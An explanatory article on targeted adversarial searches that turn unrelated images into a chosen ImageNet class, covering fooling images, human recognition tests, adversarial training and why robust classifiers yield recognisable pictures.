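# Turning arbitrary images into a classifier's target class: what the results show about what the classifier has learned

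## How an unrelated image is turned into a target class

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The most widely used list comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, including "ostrich", "garbage truck" and "golden retriever". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes these parameters until the network labels most of its example photographs correctly.

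A researcher can also leave the parameters alone and adjust the picture. She starts with an image unrelated to ostriches, such as a grey square, random noise or a photograph of a school bus, and changes the pixels in small steps until the network classifies it as "ostrich" with near certainty. The original picture is the start image, the intended label is the target class, and the procedure is a targeted search. People sometimes see the target class in the finished picture, but often they see only noise or the original school bus. In either case, all the information about ostriches used to change the picture came from the network, so researchers treat such pictures as evidence of what a classifier has learned and how far its boundary for a class differs from the one people would draw.

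### What the classifier computes

To the network, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel. That makes 150,528 values, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). From these the network computes one score z per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

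The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. If one picture morphs slowly into another with a different label, the top class changes at some point along the way. The decision boundary is the set of all such points.

Softmax computes class probabilities from only the differences between scores. In a 1,000-class network, a class whose score is 12 above each of the others gets a probability of 0.994. The probabilities must add up to one, and an ordinary ImageNet classifier has no output for "none of these", so it divides all of the probability among the 1,000 classes even when the image is a grey square. Each class could get 0.001, but ordinary training doesn't enforce that.

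The error of a network on a training example is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change with a slight increase in each parameter. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

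### The search, step by step

The same calculation works on the image. As the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, one can take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters, and it then shows which pixels to brighten or darken. For a targeted search, the target class stands in for the correct label:

1. Choose a start image, a target class and a perturbation budget, which is the largest total change allowed from the start image.
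2. Run the current image through the classifier and compute the loss, −log p(target).
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move the pixel values a small step against the gradient, so that the target's probability rises.
5. If the image has now left the budget, pull it back to the nearest image inside it. Clip any value below 0 or above 1.
6. Repeat from step 2, for a fixed number of steps or until the target's probability is high enough.

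The pulling back in step 5 is called projection, and the whole loop is called projected gradient descent. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran it for between 200 steps at their smallest budget and 2,000 at their largest. The loop uses no photograph of the target and never checks whether the picture looks like anything.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the untargeted version of the attack, which only increases the loss on the correct label. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is some evidence that the result reflects the classifier rather than a chance starting point. But they allowed only small changes to each image, and a search without that limit has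 far more possible endpoints, so its outcome may depend more on where it starts.

A budget limits how far the image can change, and this distance is usually measured with one of two norms. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single value. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets every value change by up to four of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. An L2 budget lets the search change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone.

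L2 distances are hard to interpret without a scale. Gaziv and colleagues calculate that, at 224 by 224 pixels, the largest possible distance between two images is about 388 (all black to all white), and two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. An L2 change of 30, spread evenly, moves each pixel value by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 brightness levels. No image is more than 194 from a uniform mid-grey square, so a budget larger than that doesn't limit a search that starts from the square. A search with no budget is called unbounded, though its pixel values must still stay within the valid range.

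### A worked example with four pixels

A small example uses a 2 by 2 grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, and a classifier with two classes, A and B. The classifier only multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds the results to get s, which is A's score minus B's. Clockwise from the top left, the weights are +2, −2, +2, −2. With two classes, softmax reduces to p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). For the grey image, s = 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so p(A) = 0.5 and the image is exactly on the decision boundary.

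When A is the target, the gradient of −log p(A) with respect to a pixel is −(1 − p(A)) times that pixel's weight. Stepping against the gradient therefore brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the two with negative weights. If each pixel moves by 0.3, each adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the score.

| Change per pixel (L-infinity) | L2 length of the change | Pixels, clockwise from top left | Score | Probability of A |
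| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.917 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 0.982 |

At 0.5 the pixels reach the ends of their range and the search ends. The result is a checkerboard that shows the signs of the weights. If A is the class "ostrich", this checkerboard is the most ostrich-like image the classifier allows, and it accurately shows what raises the score, whether or not a person would recognise it. The score depends heavily on the direction in which each pixel moves. Of the 16 ways to move each pixel up or down by 0.3, one reaches 2.4 and six leave the score at 0.

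Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the same kind of picture for a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The picture showed the sign of each pixel's weight, and they reported that a human observer could not readily connect the pattern with 3s or 7s. Yet shifting every pixel by 0.25 along that pattern, away from the correct digit, raised the error rate to 99%. The classifier's score is a sum over pixels, so when an image has more pixels, each one can change less for the same effect. In a deep network the effective weights change as the image changes, so the search has to recompute the gradient after every step.

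### Small changes, large changes and blank starts

The research began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest L2 change to an ordinary picture that would give it a chosen label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They succeeded with every network and image they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though the average change per pixel value was about 0.0065, less than two brightness levels. Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, but directed changes about one sixteenth the size of that noise reduced its accuracy to zero.

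When the change is that small, nobody disputes what the right answer is. The picture still shows a bus, so "ostrich" is an error.

Because these images keep their original labels, they can also serve as training data. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly renewed pool of them into the training of a small digit classifier, and Mądry and colleagues later gave the method, called adversarial training, its standard form. Each training step searches within a small budget for the change that most raises the loss on a training image, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image under its original label. The result is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% in 2017 with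 an L-infinity budget of 8/255. In Bunzel's survey *VanillaBench* (2026), the most robust network for that budget reaches 75.28%, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, 5.9 points below that of the best classifier trained only on ordinary labelled images. On ImageNet, one of the strong networks tested by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, gets 79.7% of unaltered images right and 62.3% under attack at 4/255. As they point out, the method constrains the classifier only close to natural images and does not directly determine where its boundaries lie further away.

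Targeted searches often allow much larger changes. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained one of their networks with an L2 budget of 3.5, then used a budget of 300 to turn photographs into other classes. That is more than twice the distance between two typical photographs. After a change that large, the original label may no longer be correct. Mądry and colleagues note that anyone allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. An even larger budget can turn a photograph of a dog into an actual photograph of a bird, which the classifier should label "bird". Someone therefore has to look at a heavily changed photograph before calling the classifier wrong.

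A blank or noise starting image has no true label. Goodfellow and colleagues place such inputs in a "rubbish class", for which the classifier should ideally spread its probability almost evenly across the classes. When the search ends in an image that the classifier confidently labels "ostrich", that label can only be checked against what people see. The label is right if people see an ostrich; otherwise the picture is what Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, called a fooling image.

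Reznik and colleagues caution that fooling images are limited evidence of what a classifier has learned. Training teaches a classifier to tell its classes apart, but usually not to tell them from images that contain no object. A confident label for static therefore differs from what people would say, but it is weak evidence about where the classifier's boundary between ostriches and cranes lies.

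### Finding out whether people see the target

An image counts as recognisable here if people identify it as the target class. Studies test this in quite different ways, and the same set of images can look like a success or a failure depending on the method.

Researchers often judge by eye whether an image looks like its target class. This is easy and probably fine for extreme cases, but they already know the target, which can influence what they see. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) observed that some fooling images start to make sense once one has read the label. They also pointed out that researchers had often declared such images unrecognisable without testing anybody. Hand-picking examples can also bias the judgement, and Santurkar and colleagues avoided this by showing randomly selected ones.

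In a forced-choice test, participants pick a label from a list. Zhou and Firestone showed 200 people 48 fooling images, each with the network's label and one other label drawn at random. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then offered all 48 labels at once and reported that 88% of participants did better than chance, but two matches in 48 were enough to count as better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that average agreement with the network was about 10%, against a chance level of 2%. This average is a better measure of how recognisable the images are than the share of participants who beat chance.

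The choice of wrong answers on the list matters at least as much. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the images and offered four labels for each. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were drawn at random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared the image's obvious features, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With random alternatives, a person can pick "volcano" by noticing the colour, without seeing a volcano. The list also doesn't normally include "nothing", so someone who sees only static still has to choose a label.

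Reznik and colleagues had ten people choose between two labels for each of their images, and predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine. These predictions were right about 85% of the time. Because people don't always agree, this is a more sensible ceiling for a classifier's accuracy than 100%.

In free naming, participants write down whatever they see instead of choosing from a list. This is the hardest test to pass by guessing, so a correct answer is stronger evidence of recognition than it is in a forced choice. But free naming can miss real recognition, because many ImageNet classes are too fine-grained for most people to name (Gaziv and colleagues used nine broad animal classes for this reason), and someone has to decide whether "bird" counts as a correct answer for "indigo bunting". Zhou and Firestone came close to free naming in an experiment that asked "What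 is this?", but participants still chose from the 48 fixed labels.

Some studies use a second network instead of people to classify the images, which is quick and scales to any number of images. But Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples, images made to mislead one network, often misled others too, even some trained on entirely separate data. Santurkar and colleagues ran into this problem with the Inception Score, which rates generated images by how confidently another network classifies them and how varied those classifications are. Their ImageNet images scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. They did far worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues attributed the high Inception Score to their images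 being in effect adversarial examples, and so likely to get confident classifications from the second network as well.

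## Searches on standard classifiers: confident labels for unrecognisable images

Nguyen and colleagues searched for the images that a network labels most confidently, hoping these would be recognisable. They tested two standard classifiers, meaning networks trained only on ordinary labelled images. LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, learned from 60,000 MNIST images and gets 0.94% of new digits wrong. AlexNet learned from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and gets 42.6% of new ones wrong. Both networks gave near-certain labels to images in which the researchers could see no digits or objects.

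### Evolving pictures for LeNet and AlexNet

Most of these searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. At each step it copies one of these pictures, changes the copy at random and runs it through the network. The copy replaces the stored picture for any class in which it scores higher.

The images the algorithm finds depend a lot on how the program stores a picture. With direct encoding, the program stores every pixel value separately. The values start as random noise and mutate independently, so the results look like television static. The alternative is a pattern-generating network, a small formula that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. If the formula passes the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve, the picture is symmetrical from left to right, and a sine of the vertical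 coordinate gives repeating bands. One mutation can change the whole picture, and the results tend to be regular patterns.

Both encodings fooled LeNet easily. Within 50 generations, direct encoding had produced static for each of the ten digits, which LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% with both encodings. The patterned images for "1" tended to have vertical bars and those for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half, but the researchers saw no digits in them.

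Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because it had been trained on too little data, and that a network trained on ImageNet would be harder to fool. After 20,000 generations on AlexNet, direct encoding had reached a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, though for 45 classes it produced static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. The pattern-generating networks were more successful, reaching a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% counting only those it classified correctly, so a typical evolved pattern got about as much confidence as a correctly classified photograph.

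The figure for static was low because the search stopped early. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment and got 25.89% with the original settings, which try about 8,000 pictures per class, and 99.91% with 50,000. Training AlexNet on a large dataset had made the search longer but didn't prevent it from succeeding.

The patterned images got their lowest confidence scores for dogs and cats, which ImageNet divides into many breeds. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. AlexNet was trained on more images of dogs and cats than of most other things, which may make it harder to fool about them. Alternatively, a pattern that raises the score for one breed of spaniel may also raise it for the others, so that softmax splits the probability between them. If the second explanation is right, low confidence in a breed doesn't mean that the image failed to fool the network,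 which may still have put nearly all of the probability on dogs.

They also ran a gradient search on AlexNet. The start image was the average of all ImageNet images plus very slight noise, with a standard deviation of one brightness level, and the search followed the gradient until the target's probability reached 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognisable, again by the researchers' own inspection, and looked quite different from the evolved ones. (The method came from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who had added a preference for small pixel values and obtained partly recognisable pictures.)

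### What the pictures contained

Many of the patterned images contained features of their target class. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on white, the one for "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The same feature often appeared many times. Pattern-generating networks produce repetition anyway, so the researchers erased some of the copies to see whether AlexNet's confidence depended on them. In many images, its confidence dropped slightly.

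A network that checked the overall layout of an object should have become less confident as the number of copies of a part increased, because a real fox has only two ears. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that such networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features, such as textures and parts, rather than global structure.

The erasing experiment is decent evidence that AlexNet doesn't penalise extra parts, but weaker evidence that layout plays no role. A search only has to find features that distinguish its target from the other 999 classes. If stitching is enough for "baseball", the search can leave out roundness, even if roundness would also raise the score of a photograph. A fooling image therefore shows which features are sufficient for a confident label, but the network may use many others when they are present.

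The encoding used in the search can also produce recognisable pictures. On the website Picbreeder, visitors breed pictures from the same kind of pattern-generating network by choosing the ones they like, and some of these pictures are clearly recognisable. AlexNet's top label for them was often related to the name the breeder had given. The search mostly found unrecognisable patterns because they scored at least as well and were presumably easier to reach.

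The description "unrecognisable" rests on the researchers' own view of the images. They noted that some resemble the target class once the viewer knows the label, such as the chain-link fence, computer keyboard, bagel and strawberry. Several of these classes have a repeating texture or a simple outline, which a pattern generator can easily draw.

Goodfellow and colleagues objected on different grounds. They argued that the rich geometry in these pictures came from the search method, and that a network can give a false label without it. The long searches with direct encoding support this argument, since AlexNet is just as confident about static that has no stitching or buttons. The stitching does show something about AlexNet, but an image can get a high score in a great many other ways.

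Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues disputed the wider conclusion that networks and people see differently in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021). They found it paradoxical that a network could differ so much from human perception and still do human visual tasks accurately. They argued that a change computed for one image reflects that image as well as the network, so they searched for a single change that raises the target's probability on many images at once. On standard classifiers, they found patterns with visible features of the target. Their procedure also concentrates the change on regions that strongly activate the network's deeper layers, so the search probably accounts for some of the patterns' legibility, much as it accounted for the geometry in Nguyen and colleagues' images.

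### Random noise without a search

On small datasets, finding a nonsense image that gets a confident label takes hardly any searching. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to several classifiers and counted an error whenever any class received a probability above 0.5. They used 10,000 noise images for the digit classifiers and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The maxout networks in the table are a type of neural network common at the time.

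| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Digits, maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per class | 68% | 87.9% |
| Digits, linear classifier with softmax | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Digits, radial basis function network | 0% | none |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The network with separate outputs could reject all ten classes but still made an error on 68% of the noise, so the errors can't be due only to softmax having to divide all of the probability among the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the errors to linearity. The score of a linear classifier keeps growing as an image moves away from the training data, and most neural networks behave in a fairly linear way. A radial basis function network gives a high score only to images close to its stored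 reference points, so it was never confident about noise, but it generalises poorly to new digits for the same reason.

The test's numbers look worse than they are because much of the noise falls outside the range of real pixel values. The noise had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the paper's digit images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so about two thirds of the noise values could not occur in a real image. Very large values make a linear score extreme. The evolved static doesn't have this problem, because its pixels stay within the normal range.

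Plain noise also can't produce every label. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false positives "5" and none of them "8". On CIFAR-10, nearly half were labelled "frog", and none were labelled airplane, car, horse, ship or truck. Goodfellow and colleagues reached a chosen class by taking one step from the noise along the gradient for that class. On CIFAR-10, a single attempt worked every time for frogs and trucks, 24.7% of the time for airplanes and 75.3% of the time on average, so a few attempts are enough for any of the ten classes. They expected the method to do worse with more classes, because a step towards one class may raise another class's score even more.

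### Newer networks and nearly blank pictures

Nguyen and colleagues thought that networks better than AlexNet, which dates from 2012, were unlikely to change their results, and Gupta and colleagues' experiments mostly support this view. Besides AlexNet, they tested ResNet-50, which is also convolutional but deeper, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes how the patches relate to each other.

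They also added a very simple search called SPOOF. It starts from a black square and repeatedly sets one randomly chosen colour value to a random number, keeping the change only if the target's probability rises. After 50,000 attempts the picture is still nearly black, with coloured dots scattered over it. The table gives the median confidence in the target over all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Search (attempts per class) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
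| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct encoding (8,000) | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding (50,000) | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Pattern-generating networks (2,000) | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Pattern-generating networks (50,000) | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| SPOOF (50,000) | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, was the quickest of the three networks to fool with static, and SPOOF succeeded on it for every class while changing under 4% of the picture. Medians hide the classes for which the search did poorly, but these lower SPOOF's mean confidence, which was 75.42% on AlexNet and 79.53% on ResNet-50, compared with 99.41% on ViT-B/16. The three networks differ in more than their architecture, so these results don't show that transformers are inherently easier to fool. They do show that higher accuracy on photographs didn't prevent high confidence on unrecognisable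 images.

ViT-B/16 dates from 2020, and many newer vision systems have no fixed list of classes. They use an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar images get similar embeddings. OpenCLIP, an open version of OpenAI's CLIP, also embeds text, so it can classify a picture by finding which of 1,000 captions, such as "a photo of a bagel", has the embedding closest to the picture's.

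In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) applied the dot search to OpenCLIP, starting from a white square. The chosen caption ranked first among the 1,000 for 94.1% of targets, after the search changed an average of 0.29% of the colour values. The same number of random dots succeeded 0.1% of the time, which is chance. The search's dots also had a higher average similarity to the caption than real photographs of the class did (0.331 against 0.267, where 1 would be a perfect match). The ranking alone would not show confidence, because some caption always has to come first. On DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone, the search used the average embedding of each class's photographs as its target and succeeded for 85.8% of targets.

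The success rate on OpenCLIP depended heavily on the start image. It fell to 35.3% when the search started from a black square and to 0.1% when it started from dense random noise, probably because a few hundred edits have little effect on a background that is already busy. Encoders can respond to noise in other ways. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that DINOv3's internal features form smooth waves on pure white noise, though these features are not class labels.

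Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, started from a photograph and kept its correct label as the target. His search moves the picture at least a set distance from the original while keeping the label's probability high. On CIFAR-10 the largest L2 distance he used was 16, which is about 74 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. ResNet-18 still gave every picture its original label with almost complete confidence, though the objects had largely turned into coloured noise. A second network gave 48.5% of them their original label, compared with 10% expected by chance, so a fair amount of the original object must have survived. The pilot test of whether humans could still see the objects had only five participants.

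### Whether other networks give the same labels

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the patterned images depended on accidents of one network by checking how other networks labelled them. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting parameters gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved for one of them, where chance would be about 0.1%. For two LeNets the figure was 46.0%. Agreement between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network with a different architecture, was lower but still far above chance. They gave the same top label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet.

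When the two copies of AlexNet agreed on a label, the one used in the search was nearly always more confident, and both were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6.1% of the images. So the search had found features that several networks respond to, and had then tuned them to one network. Combining networks gave only some protection against such images. When the search had to raise the average confidence of three different networks, it still produced images with an average above 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations.

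The dotted pictures hardly transfer to other models. For those made for OpenCLIP, the target class ranked first only 0.6% of the time on DINOv3 and 1.1% on another version of OpenCLIP that uses larger patches. They are also fragile. Saving them as ordinary JPEG files cut the success rate on OpenCLIP from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping them to the central 90% cut it to 4.7%. Borji's pictures fall in between on transfer. A second network kept about a third of the labels on average on CIFAR-10, but only 10% on ImageNet photographs, and none at the largest distances.

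These experiments use different networks and measures, so their numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the overall pattern is plausible. A pattern generator is restricted to large, regular shapes and colours, and several networks have learned to associate some of these with the same classes. Nguyen and colleagues also averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten crops of each picture, which rules out effects that depend on the exact position of a pixel. A search that can set single pixels can use whatever quirks the network has. The patterned images are therefore better evidence than the dots of what networks in general learn from ImageNet, because the dots mostly reflect one set of parameters.

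### Training on the fooling images

Training LeNet to recognise fooling images did not stop new ones from fooling it. Nguyen and colleagues added an extra class for the fooling images, retrained the network and then evolved new images against it. They repeated this through a series of fifteen networks, adding the latest images to the training set each time. Median confidence on the new images dipped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it was 99.15% for the fifteenth, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

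On ImageNet, the researchers put 9,000 patterned images in the fooling class, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has. After a single round of retraining, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while AlexNet's error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder in the fooling class. It had learned what pattern-generated pictures look like and rejected many recognisable ones too. That explains why new patterns were less able to fool it, but gives little reason to think that it had learned to recognise a starfish more as a person does.

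Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on random noise, without losing accuracy on real images. But changing the noise by one gradient step still fooled it.

In *SPOOF*, Gupta and colleagues had less success than Nguyen and colleagues when retraining against patterned images, lowering the median confidence on AlexNet only from 90.81% to 83.97%. This may well be because they retrained just the last layer, which has to work with features the rest of the network already computes, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole network. Retraining did stop static from fooling ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. It did not help ViT-B/16, where the medians rose slightly, to 99.95% for static and 99.99% for dots, though the dot search was allowed three times as many attempts after retraining.

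Another option is to screen the inputs without changing the network. Borji tried detectors that look for low confidence, and they caught none of his pictures, as expected, since the search maximises confidence. A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of normal images caught all of them, until he made the search evade that detector too.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer in words, so unlike an ImageNet classifier they can reply that an image shows nothing. Whether they do depends on the model and the question. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, showed three small models 400 patches of solid colour and asked them to choose between "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other". When the prompt described the categories as kinds of face, with "other" meaning none of the above, Qwen2-VL-2B answered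 "human" for every patch, while LLaVA-1.5 and SmolVLM never did. With the bare category names, Qwen2-VL never answered "human" and LLaVA-1.5 did so 12% of the time. When the prompt added that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, both of these models answered "human" every time.

A flat patch is an unoptimised start image, so these answers can't come from a search exploiting the network. They come from both the model's tendencies and the wording of the prompt. When prompted only to describe such patches, Qwen2-VL described a person in all 20 it was given. Chen and colleagues got a similar effect from CLIP, which chooses the nearest text from those supplied. The larger of the two versions they tested matched 86.8% of the patches to "a human face". It matched none once the "other" category included descriptions of things that are not faces, such as textures. Much of the false confidence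 in that case came from the lack of a suitable alternative.

The evidence on larger models is patchier. In examples from *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), GPT-4V stopped identifying the contents of a photograph once the noise was heavy enough, and described the noise instead. Claude, shown an increasingly blurred photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, kept answering and ended with "Lake" at 60% confidence. These are single cases, one using noise and the other blur, and both models are now old. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested very often described images they had not been given. Such models may well report objects in static too, but the experiment did not test this because it used no images.

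The question Nguyen and colleagues asked remains open for frontier models, because none of these studies changed pixels step by step to make such a model report a chosen object in static. *GHOST* (2025) comes closest. It starts with a photograph that doesn't contain the target object and adjusts the photograph's CLIP embedding until a multimodal model reports the object with high confidence, while penalising any resemblance to a description of the object. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, then turns the embedding into a picture. The method can make a model report an object that isn't there, but it can't test how the model responds to static because the generator is built to produce natural-looking images.

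## Searches on robust classifiers: when the target becomes visible

On a standard classifier, a targeted search usually produces static, dots or repeated patterns, or leaves a starting photograph looking much the same. The same search on an adversarially trained classifier often produces a picture that looks like the target class. Both searches use the same loss and steps, and neither favours natural-looking images, so the difference must come from the classifier.

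### Results from photographs, noise and grey squares

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, noticed the effect while studying how adversarial training reduces accuracy. They first plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of single photographs. The plots looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible features of the object for adversarially trained ones, even though the researchers had only rescaled the gradients and clipped extreme values.

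The next searches were long and started from test photographs. They were untargeted, so they could end in any other class. One of the datasets was Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad kinds of animal. On this dataset, the robust network had trained with an L2 budget of 1, and the search had a budget of 40, which is about 26 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. Many of the finished pictures from the robust network could pass for another class, while the same budget on a standard network produced noisy versions of the original photograph.

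Santurkar and colleagues made the search targeted. They started from photographs of other classes and, after 500 steps, got pictures that resembled whichever class they chose. They also generated many different pictures of one class, which required many different start images. For each class, they computed the average training photograph and how pixel values varied together across the training photographs, then drew random images from a normal distribution with those statistics. They did this at a quarter of the full resolution and enlarged the results, so the start images were coarse blocks of colour. A search of 60 steps within an L2 budget of 40 turned these into fairly realistic pictures.

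A start image of this kind already contains some information about the class. If photographs of a class usually have water in them, its start images will tend to be blue before the search begins. Judging by the generated pictures alone would therefore overestimate the classifier's contribution, and the searches from unrelated photographs are the better test of what it has learned.

The image-quality scores are not very conclusive either. The ImageNet pictures were better than BigGAN's on one score but not on the other, and the Inception Score comparison also depends on picture size. BigGAN scored 233 at 256 by 256 pixels and 166.5 at 128 by 128, while the classifier's pictures were 224 by 224. On CIFAR-10 the classifier's pictures got an Inception Score of 7.5, compared with 9.2 for BigGAN's and 11.2 for real photographs. Surprisingly, the ImageNet classifier used to make the pictures was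 only 45% accurate, which is worse than AlexNet. A classifier can evidently produce recognisable pictures of many classes even if it is mediocre at labelling photographs.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) applied the search to features inside the network instead of class scores. The second-to-last layer of a classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, and each class score is a weighted sum of them. The researchers picked one of these numbers and changed an image to make it as large as possible, starting from photographs, random noise or a grey square. On a robust network, maximising a given number produced the same recognisable feature from every start image, such as stripes or red limbs. The test photographs with the highest values for that number also showed the feature, so it was unlikely to be an artefact of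 the search. On a standard network, the results mostly looked meaningless or close to the start image.

In another experiment, researchers changed one photograph until its whole list of numbers matched that of a second photograph. On a standard network, the lists became nearly identical while the picture still looked like the first photograph. On a robust network, the picture came to look like the second photograph, even when the second photograph belonged to a class the network had never seen in training. When the researchers limited how much the first photograph could change, they could not get a close match on the robust network until the limit was far larger than the budget used in training.

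In all of these papers, the researchers judged the pictures themselves, and tests with other viewers came later. The effect is usually called perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that pixel changes that raise a class score look to people like features of that class. Researchers use the term for both the gradient of a single photograph and the result of a long search, but one can show the effect without the other.

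### Why small patterns stop paying

If a small change can reverse a pattern, the search inside adversarial training will often reverse it before the network trains on the photograph. The pattern then indicates the wrong class, so training makes the network rely on it less.

Tsipras and colleagues show this with an artificial problem that has two classes, +1 and −1. The first feature of each example equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also d weak features, each random with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

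Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. Each is nearly useless alone, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. Standard training will give this mean more weight than the first feature, which is right 95% of the time.

Now an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06. Shifting all the weak features towards the wrong class moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that uses the mean is then right about 0.1% of the time. The same size of change only moves the first feature from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses it is still right 95% of the time. Adversarial training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the first feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier that is right at least 99% of the time without an attack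 is right at most 19% of the time under an attack this large.

To reach the other class on the classifier that averages, a targeted search changes each weak feature by a few hundredths, which nobody would notice against noise with a standard deviation of 1. On the robust classifier, it has to move the first feature from −1 to above 0, which is easy to see.

Real data behave similarly, at least in a simple case. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored them. Training a standard classifier on only the strongly related pixels also made it fairly robust, even without attacks during training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that adversarial training shifts deep networks'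 sensitivity from fine detail to coarse structure, and they use this to explain why some other training methods give less robust features.

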